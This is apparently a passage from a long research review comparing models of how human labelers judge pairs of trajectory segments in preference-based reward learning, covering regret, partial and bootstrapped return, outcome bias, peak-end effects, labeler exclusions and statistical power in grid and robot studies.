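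People also act on these judgments when money is involved. In the three experiments of *Good decision vs. good results*, one person invested on behalf of another, who knew the exact strategy. The random result still strongly affected how the second person rated and paid the investor.

Baron and Hershey call this a bias partly because most of the subjects they asked agreed that outcomes shouldn't count. But most of the online workers thought they should take the outcome into account. Their average answers were above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes", and only 44 people leaned toward no. Even those 44 rated successful decisions higher, by 0.64 standard deviations. The delivery task's original subjects came from the same online marketplace, so people like them may not see judging by results as a mistake, and a better question may not change how they judge.

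### From rating a decision to comparing two paths

The regret model assumes that people ignore luck completely, which these experiments make unlikely. But they don't show that people judge only by outcomes. In Aiyer and colleagues' study, the average rating of the decision to operate stayed above zero even when the operation failed, so people still gave the decision some credit.

A model between the two extremes could score a segment by w × luck − regret, where w is the weight that people give to luck. A w of 0 gives the regret model, and a w of 1 gives the change in expected return. In the gamble at even odds, any w above about 0.05 makes people more likely to prefer the safe action than the losing gamble. The regret model's most striking prediction would therefore fail even if people very nearly followed the model.

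The psychological studies are a weak basis for estimating w, because rating a described decision differs from choosing between two paths. Participants in those studies judged the quality of a decision, so letting luck affect their answers looks like an error. Participants in the tunnel task instead say which path they prefer, and they can reasonably prefer the van that ended up closer to its destination. Outcomes might therefore count for more in the tunnel task. But they might also count for less, because a few dollars of road costs are far less vivid than a failed heart operation.

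Seeing both paths at once could also change how people judge them. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, compared two parents who each leave a two-year-old alone beside a bath. One child drowns and the other is fine. People who read only about the drowning judged the parent more harshly than people who read only about the other child, but the vast majority of those who read both stories blamed the parents equally. Kneer and Machery attribute the harsher judgments to people thinking, once they know an accident happened, that it had been more likely all along. If the same holds for vans, showing two paths side by side should bring choices closer to what the regret model predicts, especially if subjects know the odds.

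But Baron and Hershey's gamblers knew the odds and rated both results, and luck still had a large effect. Blame may follow different rules from judgments about money. Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, even found that people gave outcomes more weight when they evaluated two individuals together. That result is weak evidence until someone independently replicates it. Many Co-Authors, a site where Francesca Gino's co-authors report where the data in their papers came from and whether they decided to retract, has a page for this paper.

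### A decisive test

An experiment could settle the question by using pairs in which luck affects where the vans end up. In the simplest kind, both vans enter the same tunnel and come out in different places. The regret model predicts an even split at every reward scale, so a consistent preference for the luckier van would count against it however noisy people are. In another kind, one van makes the right decision but ends up badly, while the other makes a mistake but ends up well. The two models predict opposite preferences for these pairs, and people's answers would help to estimate w. Bad luck would also have to cause a large loss, for example because a van can't re-enter a tunnel.

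As in a deterministic task, the segments should stop before the task ends, and some pairs should start in different places. All the pairs in the tunnel study started in the same cell, so the expected-return model would have had the same 67.8 percent accuracy.

The experiments also need more people. An 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 55–45 split from an even one requires about 780 independent answers on pairs where the models disagree. Answers from the same person are not independent. If their correlation is only 0.05 and each person judges 50 such pairs, the experimenters need about 2,700 answers from 54 people for each question they want to test. They would also have to check that subjects know the odds, since someone who thinks that a tunnel usually leads somewhere good will judge the decision using different odds from those in the formula.

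## Other explanations of how people judge sequences

The value-based models assume that people judge positions correctly, but someone who is wrong about where a tunnel leads will not. People may also respond to things the formulas leave out, such as the order of good and bad moments or how well the same agent behaved earlier. Marklund and Van Roy designed bootstrapped return for choices between segments, but have tested it only in theory and simulation. Other researchers have collected human data on similar options, on the order of events, and on an agent's past behavior, but they asked for different kinds of judgment.

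### Forecasts that may be wrong

Marklund and Van Roy replace the optimal value of the end state with the person's own forecast, written here as F:

bootstrapped return = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ + F(sₙ)

F(sₙ) is the total reward that the person expects after the segment, whether or not that forecast is accurate. If the forecast equals the optimal value, the formula becomes the expected-return model. Marklund and colleagues used this special case in their 2025 proof about means and ends.

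In the 2024 paper's example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly, and some people believe it can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right. Suppose the grid is a row of nine cells, with the robot starting in cell 2 and the treasure in cell 9, and each move gives a reward of −1. Segment A moves the robot one cell left, and segment B moves it two cells right. The table omits the treasure's reward because it is the same in every forecast.

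| Score | Segment A | Segment B | Predicted chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | 27% |
| Bootstrapped return, correct forecast | −1 − 8 = −9 | −2 − 5 = −7 | 88% |
| Bootstrapped return, person thinks the row wraps around | −1 − 1 = −2 | −2 − 4 = −6 | 2% |

If the row does not wrap around, the regret model predicts an 88 percent chance that the person picks B, whatever they believe. If someone picks A, an algorithm that assumes the regret model and knows the real map will therefore wrongly infer that something on the left is valuable. An algorithm that assumes bootstrapped return fits the rewards and the forecasts as separate unknowns, so it can attribute the choice to a mistaken forecast.

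Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works in principle. They assume that a reward function can represent the person's goals, and that the person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They also assume the person expects the effects of any segment to fade in the long run. Under these assumptions, if a reward function and a set of forecasts together reproduce all of the person's preferences between segments, the reward function must match the person's goals.

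A simulation on a 5 by 5 grid used two artificial people with the same goal, one of whom believed that the grid wraps around. The algorithm recovered the shared reward function from either person's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards between 0 and 1. That is about eight times as many answers as the original delivery dataset contains, although the delivery task has only six payoffs to learn. Learning was slower when the forecasts were large compared with the rewards.

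Neither paper includes human subjects, and no human test of the model seems to exist. Existing data can't easily replace one. Bootstrapped return differs from regret by using the person's forecast and by ignoring the start state. The second difference disappears when both segments start in the same state. Subjects in the delivery task had practiced on the map, so their forecasts were probably good enough that both models predict the same choice for most pairs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used shared starts in most of their later experiments, so those answers support bootstrapped return about as well as they support regret. The 2022 answers include different starts, but the fitted weight on the start value was about halfway between the values the two models require.

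Finding people with mistaken forecasts would not be enough to separate the models if the two sequences in each pair still had the same start. Someone who believes that the row wraps around could also calculate regret from that belief, giving A a regret of 0 and B a regret of 4. They would then choose A just as often as the bootstrapped-return model predicts.

Pairs that end in the same state provide a better test, because both segments have the same forecast and the experimenter doesn't need to know it. Suppose one van starts three cells from the destination and drives straight there over white road. Another starts next to the destination, drives one cell away, comes back and then arrives. Both collect $48, so bootstrapped return predicts an even split. The regret model gives the first van an 88 percent chance of being preferred, because the second wasted two moves. One group of pairs in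 the 2022 data has different starts and a shared final cell, so analyzing that group separately could test whether people ignore the start.

An experimenter could test the role of beliefs by teaching all subjects the same payoffs but leading half of them to think that the van can leave one edge of the map and reappear at the opposite edge. Marklund and Van Roy also note that their formula could include a term for the start state. The extended model would have both bootstrapped return and the deterministic form of regret as special cases, so experimenters could use the data to estimate how much the start state counts.

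### Similar options

The Luce–Shepard rule also works for more than two options. It gives each option a weight of exp R, where R is its reward, and divides by the total weight. If two equally good paths lead around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right, each has a 50 percent chance. Adding two more paths on the right that barely differ from the first lowers the chance of going left to 25 percent. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, argue that people would treat the three right-hand paths more like a single option. Their model divides each weight by the option's total similarity to everything on offer, including itself:

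weight of option i = exp R(i) / Σⱼ s(i, j)

Suppose the near-duplicate paths on the right have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to the path on the left. The left path then keeps its full weight and each right-hand path keeps a third of its weight, so the chance of going left stays at 50 percent.

To test this on people, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 3 who failed an attention check. Each person saw one map and was asked to choose a short path from start to goal that avoided the obstacle. The control group chose among a path on the left, its mirror image on the right, and a longer path through the obstacle, which served as the attention check. The other group had the same three options plus two more paths on the right, with the same length and number of turns as the original one on the right.

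In the control group, 47.5 percent chose the left path. Both models can use this figure to make a prediction without knowing any private reasons people have for liking one side. For the group with extra paths, the standard rule predicts that 23 percent will go left, and LESS predicts 47.5 percent. Of the 37 people in that group, 41 percent went left. This share differed significantly from the standard rule's prediction (p < 0.05) but not from that of LESS (p = 0.4).

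The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The test treats 47.5 percent as exact, but it comes from only 40 people. Allowing for chance variation in both groups raises the p-value for the standard rule from about 0.01 to about 0.08. People also favored one of the three right-hand paths over the other two, which neither model predicts. Bobu and colleagues suspect that features outside the models, such as distance from the obstacle, affected the choice.

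For pairs, LESS makes the same predictions as the ordinary logistic rule. With only two options, A's total similarity is s(A, A) + s(A, B) and B's is s(B, B) + s(B, A). The model gives every option the same similarity to itself, and A is as similar to B as B is to A, so the two totals are equal and cancel. The delivery experiments can't count for or against LESS because people compared only two segments at a time. The correction could matter if people picked the best of several clips, or in learning from demonstrations, where a person who demonstrates a path is choosing it from all the possible ones.

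### Order and endings

In a task without randomness, none of the five segment statistics depends on the order of the rewards. Suppose two vans each drive three cells over white road and hit one roadblock. One hits it on the first move, for rewards of −2, −1 and −1, and the other hits it on the last, for −1, −1 and −2. If the vans start in equally good positions and end in equally good positions, every model predicts that people will choose each van half the time. But someone who cares most about how a segment ends will prefer the van that hit the roadblock first.

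Psychologists have found strong effects of this kind. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students put one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, each student put the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water slowly warmed to 15 °C. The extra 30 seconds were still unpleasant, but less so for most students. After at most half an hour of waiting and questionnaires, the students chose which of the two trials to repeat.

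The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus more, yet 22 of the 32 participants chose to repeat the longer one. Among the 21 whose discomfort had dropped by at least 2 points on a 14-point meter, 17 chose it. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, 5 did. In a replication without the meter, 24 of 37 chose the longer trial. That result alone could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.1), but the combined result of 46 out of 69 is unlikely to be.

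These choices contradict partial return at every reward scale. The longer trial has the lower sum, so partial return predicts less than a 50 percent chance of choosing it, but two thirds of the subjects did. Adding state values doesn't change this prediction, because both trials began after a soak in room-temperature water and ended with the hand out of the cold water. An algorithm that assumed partial return would infer from these choices that the extra 30 seconds of painful water had a reward of about +0.7. Kahneman and colleagues consider the choice a mistake, because they doubt that anyone offered a towel after 60 seconds would have kept their hand in the water.

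They explain the result with the peak-end rule, which says that people judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its last one, and give little weight to how long it lasted. The worst moment was about equally bad in both trials, so this experiment is evidence that the end matters but not that the peak does. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined many studies of the rule and found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effects of duration, the beginning or the trend.

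Adding a milder ending can make an unpleasant episode seem better, even to people who didn't experience it. In an earlier study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, Varey and Kahneman showed subjects another person's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes. Subjects judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although the extra rating only added five minutes of discomfort. Poor memory also doesn't explain the choices students made between trials of holding a hand in cold water. On average they correctly judged which trial was longer, but these judgments correlated only weakly with their choices (0.16). A similar effect could therefore occur when people compare clips they have only watched, even clips of three moves, which leave little to remember.

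The peak-end rule can't replace regret as an explanation of choices in the delivery task, at least if the rule is applied to rewards. On plain white road, it predicts an even split between a van that drives toward the destination and one that drives away, just as partial return does, so it can't explain why people's choices depended on progress. It could still explain some of what the value-based models don't, especially in longer clips whose rewards vary more.

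People also care about the overall shape of a sequence, such as whether it improves. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard students about free dinners at a French and a Greek restaurant. Most preferred the French one, and 80 percent of those would rather have it in one month than in two. But when they had to schedule a dinner at each restaurant, 57 percent put the French dinner second.

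The preference for improvement was stronger when the events were close together. Of 48 museum visitors who had to schedule one weekend with an irritating aunt and another with friends, 90 percent put the aunt first if the weekends were consecutive, but only 52 percent did if they were six months apart. The moves in a clip are seconds apart, which by this logic should encourage people to see them as one sequence.

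In a larger test, 52 museum visitors rated 30 orderings of the same five weekends on a scale from 1 to 10. One weekend was very enjoyable (worth 2), two were moderately enjoyable (1 each), and two were boring (0). Every ordering adds up to 4, so partial return predicts equal ratings. Average ratings ranged from 3.3 for 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 to 7.3 for 1, 0, 1, 0, 2.

Loewenstein and Prelec explain the ratings by comparing each sequence with one that spreads the same total evenly. After each weekend t, they calculate

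dₜ = (enjoyment an even spread would have given by then) − (enjoyment so far)

A positive d means that the person has saved good things for later. The value of a sequence is then

value = total enjoyment + β Σ dₜ + σ Σ |dₜ|

A positive β means that a person prefers sequences that improve, and a negative σ means that they prefer good events to be spread out. Of the 52 people, 40 had a positive β and 35 had a negative σ. The d values sum to +2 for the best-rated sequence and −5 for the worst-rated.

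The model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.60 with people's ratings when the value of a moderately enjoyable weekend was also fitted to each person, and 0.52 when that value was fixed at 1. The average correlation was 0.38 for a standard model that only gives earlier or later weekends more weight, apparently also with the value fixed at 1.

People's preference for spreading out good events is a deeper problem for the segment statistics. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 51 museum visitors to choose between plans for five Saturday dinners. With every other dinner at home, 88 percent chose to have a French dinner on the third weekend rather than the first. When both plans also included a lobster dinner on the fifth weekend, only 49 percent did. If people added up a separate score for each dinner, the lobster would count equally in both plans and cancel out. A preference model that learns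 a different weight for each moment could reproduce a preference for good endings, but it could reproduce this shift only if the weights also depended on the rest of the segment.

None of this shows how large such effects are for trajectory segments. The subjects were planning imaginary events in their own lives, and some of the reasons Loewenstein and Prelec give, such as looking forward to a good dinner, hardly apply to watching a van. A direct test would use pairs that differ only in the order of the rewards, like the two vans with roadblocks.

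### What the agent did before

A viewer may also compare an agent with its own past behavior. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The trainers therefore rated single actions rather than comparing segments.

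The researchers told each trainer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and had it behave that way for two rounds. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour, so the trainers' feedback on the first step concerned the same action in the same place.

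The last two columns of the table show what two models would predict if, for illustration, the bad route were worth 2, the detour 8 and the best route 10.

| Behavior in the first two rounds | Average feedback on the same step | Compared with the dog's usual behavior | Compared with the best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +6 | −2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | 0 | −2 |
| Good | −10.8 | −2 | −2 |

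Trainers rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. Feedback after bad behavior differed significantly from feedback in each of the other groups (p < 0.01). A model based on optimal values alone can't explain this, because it gives the same action the same score.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows the advantage over the current policy, which is how much better an action is than what the agent would usually do. This explains why a teacher might praise a mediocre action at first and punish it later, once the learner can do better. But it doesn't fit all three groups. A dog that behaved exactly as usual should have received feedback near zero, but it got the lowest average. Trainers may have given credit for improvement while also comparing the dog's route with the best one. Marklund and colleagues cite earlier work by Ho and others (2015) in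 which people's feedback often reflected how good an action was compared with the optimal one.

This result may not carry over to comparisons. A trainer can use praise to encourage a learner, but someone comparing two clips has no need to encourage either agent. The baseline can also cancel out. In a task without randomness, a clip's advantages over the current policy add up to its partial return plus the value of continuing with that policy from the clip's last state, minus the value of doing so from its first state. If both clips show the same agent starting from the same state, the starting value cancels, leaving bootstrapped return, which includes a forecast that the agent will carry on as before. Assmus and colleagues base their model on a similar forecast.

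An experiment could test this by changing only what people know about the driver. Suppose two segments start in the same cell and have the same partial return. One ends with the van next to both the destination and a sheep, and the other ends three cells from the destination on an empty white road. For a perfect driver, the first position is worth $50 and the second $48. If subjects have watched the driver hit the sheep half the time in such positions, the first is worth $0 on average, and they should prefer the second. The regret model predicts that subjects will prefer the first segment in both cases, because it uses each position's value under optimal driving.

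## Differences between people and the effect of exclusions

Two people who learn the same payoffs can still judge a van differently, since one may consider what the driver should have done while the other looks only at where the van ended up. The delivery studies show little about such differences because they pool the subjects' answers and fit one model to them. Knox and colleagues had about 36 usable answers per person but only about 1.5 per pair, too few to show whether people disagree about a given pair.

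Neither Knox and colleagues nor Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report fitting a model to each person, and no later reanalysis of the released data seems to have done so. The 2022 team deleted the worker IDs after using them to match answers with survey results, so a per-person fit is possible only if the released file groups the answers by person in some other way.

The later data look more promising. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked whether subjects who followed the regret rule more closely in practice also did so in the main task, so they must have been able to link each answer to a subject. They found no clear relationship, but each person had only six practice pairs. The control groups in the training and question studies were given the same lesson and asked the same question, and they apparently judged mostly the same pairs. Comparing the two groups' answers pair by pair would show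 how often two people agree.

### How pooling can mislead

The weights fitted to the 2022 answers suggest that people give the start state about half the weight that regret requires. But quite different populations could produce similar weights:

| Population | Start value | Partial return | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives the start half weight | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Half judge by regret, half by expected return | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
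| Half judge by regret, half by partial return | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fitted to the 2022 answers | −0.53 | 1.0 | 0.94 |

The first two populations have the same average weights, although nobody in the second gives the start half weight. The third matches the data less well because its end weight is too low.

If some people judge by regret and others ignore where a trajectory starts, a regret-based algorithm would learn more from the first group, so it would be worth an engineer's time to identify them. If everyone gives the start half weight, selecting people won't help.

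In the earlier example, one van drives three cells closer from ten cells away, and a second drives three cells further off from two cells away. At the fitted noise level, regret judges choose the first van 88 percent of the time and expected-return judges choose it 34 percent of the time. An even mix of the two groups would choose it 61 percent of the time, and if everyone gave the start half weight, they would choose it 66 percent of the time. These totals are hard to tell apart, but each person's choices over several pairs would show whether the group was mixed. Over ten pairs with the same differences in value, 98 percent of regret judges would choose the first van at least seven times, compared with only 2 percent of expected-return judges.

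The gap between 61 and 66 percent also shows that averaging weights is only approximate, because the logistic function is curved. Differences in noise also affect the averages. If the regret judges' weights were twice as large because they answered more consistently, the same rough averaging would require them to make up only about 36 percent of the population to produce a start weight of −0.53.

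The approximation is worst for pairs in which only one van arrives. Suppose both vans drive perfectly, but one reaches the destination and the other stops three cells short. Partial-return judges almost always choose the van that arrives, while regret judges split evenly, so an even mix of the two groups chooses it about 75 percent of the time. The averaged weights in the third row of the table predict nearly 100 percent. To avoid such heavily penalized errors, a pooled fit would have to raise the end weight toward the weight on partial return. A sizable group of partial-return judges is therefore less implausible than it seems from the table. Anyone with the released pairs could check this by simulating each population's answers and fitting the three weights to them, without knowing who gave which answer.

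Researchers who train language models have encountered a similar problem. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes work by Dumoulin and others that compares one rater who likes both short and long texts but not middling ones with two raters who each like one of the extremes. A model trained on the single rater's preferences behaves very differently from one trained on the pair's. In synthetic tests, Dumoulin and others could recover several raters' preferences by fitting one model per rater. Their method requires the number of raters, but not who gave each answer.

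### Who was excluded

In most of the groups with published figures, about half of the people or more did not make it into the analysis:

| Study and group | People tested | People removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 study | 143 | 93 | 65% |
| Training study, control | 19 | 9 | 47% |
| Training study, partial-return lesson | 19 | 9 | 47% |
| Training study, regret lesson | 11 | 1 | 9% |
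| Question study, control | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Question study, "immediate outcomes" | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| Question study, "better decision-making" | 22 | 13 | 59% |

The training study excluded 19 of 49 people, and the question study excluded 33 of 60. In the 2022 study, 58 people failed the comprehension survey, and 35 of the remaining 85 preferred a collision with a sheep at least once. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues lost the records of excluded subjects in the display study through a data management error, and they don't report how many people were excluded from the space and tunnel studies.

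Excluding people who don't know the payoffs is reasonable, because the analysis scores every choice by the taught values, but it can also favor models that assume competence. A regret model assumes that people recognize good decisions, so someone who is mistaken about which routes are good will appear to choose erratically. Bootstrapped return allows for mistaken forecasts, which the excluded subjects were probably the most likely to make.

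The survey also partly selects for planning. Two of its seven questions ask whether hitting a roadblock or driving over brick can ever be a good choice. To see that it can, a subject has to compare an immediate cost with the cost of a longer route, which is closer to the value-based models than to partial return. The pass mark was 4.5 out of 7, so a subject who missed both questions could still pass, but only by losing no more than half a point on the rest. The team chose the pass mark after looking at the distribution of scores, and they don't report whether a different one would have changed the results.

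The sheep rule does not directly favor regret over partial return, since both predict that people will avoid the collision. But it removes people whose answers would have lowered both models' accuracy, and some of them may have understood the task. If a subject saw ten pairs with a collision in only one segment and had a 5 percent chance of slipping on each, the chance of at least one slip would be 40 percent. The actual rate was 35 out of 85, or 41 percent. The number of such pairs each person saw is not reported.

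The 2022 losses therefore cover only the 35 percent of subjects who passed both checks. These subjects may fairly represent the labelers an engineer would use after similar screening, but the losses provide little evidence about people who label without a lesson or a test.

Exclusions cause a different problem in the training study. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but the team removed people after the lesson, and the lesson may have affected who passed. Only 1 of 11 people who learned the regret rule failed, compared with 18 of 38 in the other two groups. A difference this large would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time. People who had practiced working out a van's highest possible final score were probably better prepared for the questions about roadblocks and brick.

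The comparison is therefore between nearly everyone who received the regret lesson and about half of the controls. This could hide part of the lesson's effect, because the control group had lost its weaker members. It also makes it harder to tell whether the lesson changed how people judge or helped them understand the task. Analyzing everyone assigned to each group, including those who failed, would avoid the uneven selection. This is less of a concern in the question study, where the exclusion rates are fairly similar.

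### Hundreds of answers from ten people

The significance tests in the later studies treat each answer as a separate piece of evidence. But a person who ignores the start state in one pair will probably ignore it in the next, so 50 answers from one person reveal less about people in general than single answers from 50 people. If each of the people gives m answers, and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, the effective number of answers is roughly

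effective answers = total answers / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ten people give 50 answers each, the 500 answers are equivalent to 145 independent ones when answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, and to 46 when the correlation is 0.2. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use paired tests that match answers about the same segments across groups. These tests account for some pairs of segments being easier to compare than others, but not for differences between people.

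The regret lesson's 6.6-point effect has a p-value of about 0.02 if people do not differ in underlying accuracy. If accuracy instead varies between people with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the p-value rises to about 0.17, even though the correlation between one person's answers is only about 0.03. Under the same assumption, the partial-return lesson's 21.8-point effect would still be more than four standard errors from zero. The larger effects would probably survive an analysis that accounts for differences between people, but the smaller ones may not.

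A simple remedy is to calculate each person's accuracy, then randomly reassign people to the groups many times. The p-value is the share of reassignments that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. The same principle applies to the 2022 losses, where regret's lead of about 85 log units averages 1.7 per person. How certain that lead is depends on how much it varies among the 50 subjects, which resampling people instead of answers would measure.

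A mixed-effects model would go further by giving each person i a separate set of weights:

P(person i prefers A) = logistic(aᵢ × start difference + bᵢ × partial-return difference + cᵢ × end difference)

Each difference is A's value minus B's. The model assumes that people's weights vary around a population average, and it estimates both the average and the spread. It pulls the estimates for people with few informative answers toward the average, so it can work with 36 answers per person. The usual version assumes a bell-shaped spread, which would describe two distinct types of people badly. An analyst should therefore also fit a model with separate groups for people who judge by regret, expected return and partial return, and check which version better predicts answers not used in fitting.

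### How much raters disagree

The training study offers limited evidence of individual differences. Its ten subjects rated their agreement with the regret rule on a seven-point scale, with a mean of 6.3 and a variance of 1.61. If this is the ordinary variance of the ten ratings, only one set of whole-number answers fits: seven 7s, a 6, a 5 and a 3. In that case, most people always agreed with the rule, but one leaned toward disagreement.

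Studies of robot behavior also find some disagreement. *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023) reports separate results for five people who compared robot-hand movements on two tasks. Most, but not all, of their scores agreed with the overall preference. Each person judged a different random sample of pairs, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from differences between the samples.

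*Video2World* (2026) had three people judge each comparison, although they compared computer-generated interactive worlds, not trajectory segments. All three agreed on the direction of preference in 31 of 81 comparisons, or 38 percent. Agreement this low could occur even if the raters had the same standards. If all three had the same 70 percent chance of choosing A, and never called a tie, they would be unanimous 37 percent of the time.

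An experimenter has to show the same person the same pair more than once to separate noise from lasting differences between people. Disagreement between people is unsurprising if they often contradict themselves, but if each person is consistent and they still disagree, they probably judge differently. *FARPLS* (2024), a study of a labeling system for robot trajectories, had participants label 115 pairs and used ten pairs to measure consistency. *Video2World* also included one unannounced repeat per rater. The delivery studies could easily add repeats, ideally with the left and right segments swapped.

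### When people know they are training an AI

People may also differ in how they think their answers will be used. Someone who believes an agent will learn from a comparison may pick the segment that sets a better example, even if they prefer the other segment's outcome.

Experiments with the ultimatum game suggest that this is a real possibility. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, found that people rejected more unfair offers when they were training an AI, even though this cost them money and even when they would never encounter the AI again.

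Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found the same shift across five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. It persisted when participants played again after learning that their answers would no longer train an AI. A labeler's earlier work could therefore affect their later answers, which is another reason not to treat those answers as independent.

It is less clear whether people were deliberately teaching. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool notes that the researchers did not ask about motives, and that the task may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested this in three further experiments where accepting unfair offers would have maximized participants' current and future rewards. People training the AI still rejected them,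 which suggests they relied more on intuition than calculation.

Fairness plays no part in the delivery task, so these results don't predict which preference model would fit better there. People who want to teach good driving could choose more by regret, but those who want to encourage a struggling driver could reward improvement, as the trainers of the virtual dog did. None of the delivery experiments varied what subjects believed their answers would be used for. Telling a random half of the subjects that a van would learn from their choices would test whether this belief matters, and fitting the models to each person separately would show whether everyone responds the same way.

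## Evidence from robots, games and other richer domains

Every experiment so far that scored rival preference models against a taught reward used a grid, including the space-themed one. In real training runs, people label clips of walking robots, video games or cars. The grid studies held several things fixed, and changing any of them could change which model does best.

**Segment length.** The segments lasted three moves, so most consequences of a decision came after the clip ended, where only the value-based models include them. If a clip shows the arrival or the crash, partial return includes that payoff too, and the models' predictions are closer together. This effect depends on how much of the task the clip covers. A robot clip may contain 50 to 100 steps and still last only a few seconds of a task that runs for 1,000 steps. Longer clips also reduce the effect of bad forecasts if viewers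 discount the future. In the analysis by Assmus and colleagues, an error in the viewer's forecast is multiplied by γ^(L−1), where L is the number of steps and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, 96 percent of the error remains after 5 steps and 61 percent after 50.

Subjects in the delivery task see the whole map, and every mistake is a distinct wrong move. In continuous control, nearly every action falls slightly short of the best one. A clip with 100 actions that each lose 0.01 has the same regret as a clip with one mistake that loses 1, but a viewer will probably notice only the single mistake. So regret might predict choices less well in continuous control than on a grid, and a model that gives more weight to striking moments might do better.

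The delivery task has an additive reward made up of six payoffs, which subjects learn in advance. A simulated runner instead earns reward for its speed at every step, so partial return captures most of what matters unless the runner is about to fall. A maze may give reward only at the goal, which makes ties in partial return common. Regret's lead over partial return should therefore shrink in tasks like the runner and grow in tasks like the maze. Some goals also depend on history. For example, a reward for a double backflip has to count rotations, which the robot's current position doesn't record.

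On a grid, a computer can find every state's optimal value exactly. In a continuous task, the experimenter has to estimate these values, usually by training an agent, and errors in the estimates would make the regret model fit people's choices less well even if people followed it perfectly. Viewers also have to estimate the best possible performance, and few people know how fast a one-legged robot can hop.

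### Labels from contractors

Christiano and colleagues collected labels from contractors for Atari games and simulated robots. The contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, spending 3 to 5 seconds on each pair. The clips usually started in different states, which the delivery studies suggest matters for telling the models apart. But the team fitted only the partial-return model, because it aimed to train agents.

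On some tasks, human labels trained better agents than the benchmark's own reward did. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people's answers may produce a better-shaped reward, meaning one that gives credit for progress before the payoff arrives. We would expect this if people consider where a clip leads. The algorithm would then learn something close to the optimal advantage, which Knox and colleagues describe as highly shaped because the immediate reward already contains the information needed to act well. However, the contractors may also have valued things that the benchmark's reward leaves out, and the labels can't distinguish these explanations.

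### Learned weights over moments

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, proposed that people give some moments in a clip more weight than others. Their model scores a clip of H steps as

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

Each reward rₜ can depend on everything in the clip up to step t, and each weight wₜ can depend on the whole clip. A neural network learns both from people's choices. If the weights are equal and each reward depends only on the current state and action, the model reduces to partial return, apart from the scale.

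The paper's authors supplied the human labels themselves by comparing 3-second clips of a four-legged robot in a maze, one- and two-legged runners, and a robot arm, with 100 to 1,000 pairs per dataset. They trained different networks on the same labels, then trained agents on the learned rewards. They also repeated the process with labels from a script that always picked the clip with more benchmark reward. The table gives average scores. For the maze and the runners, 0 is random behavior and 100 is expert behavior, and for the arm, scores are success rates in percent.

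| Task | Source of labels | Equal weights, no history | Preference Transformer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | People | 20.2 | 49.4 | 29.2 |
| Maze | Script | 26.3 | 50.0 | 23.7 |
| Runners | People | 62.4 | 83.7 | 21.3 |
| Runners | Script | 79.6 | 80.1 | 0.5 |
| Robot arm | People | 72.8 | 74.7 | 1.9 |
| Robot arm | Script | 77.3 | 77.6 | 0.3 |

Most of the new model's advantage in the maze has little to do with human psychology. It leads by nearly as much on the scripted labels, even though those labels were generated by comparing partial returns. Kim and colleagues suspect that using the history lets the network learn a better-shaped reward.

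The runners look more promising, because the new model has a clear advantage there only with human labels. But one of the four runner datasets accounts for about 86 percent of that advantage. On that dataset, the equal-weights model averaged 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30 across eight runs, so training may have failed in most of them.

The new model is also too flexible to identify how people choose. Its last reward, r_H, can depend on the whole clip, so the network could put all the weight on it and closely imitate regret or expected return. In two maze clips shown in the paper, the learned weights rise sharply when the robot turns toward the goal and when it flips over. These are sensible moments to notice, but tracking the labelers' eyes would show more directly what they noticed.

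Written rules also shaped the labels. In the maze, the labeler had to mark down a robot that was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other robot. For the runners, an unsteady landing or an imminent fall counted against a clip even if the robot had covered more ground. These rules told labelers to consider what was likely to happen after the clip ended, so we can't tell from the labels whether people would do so unprompted.

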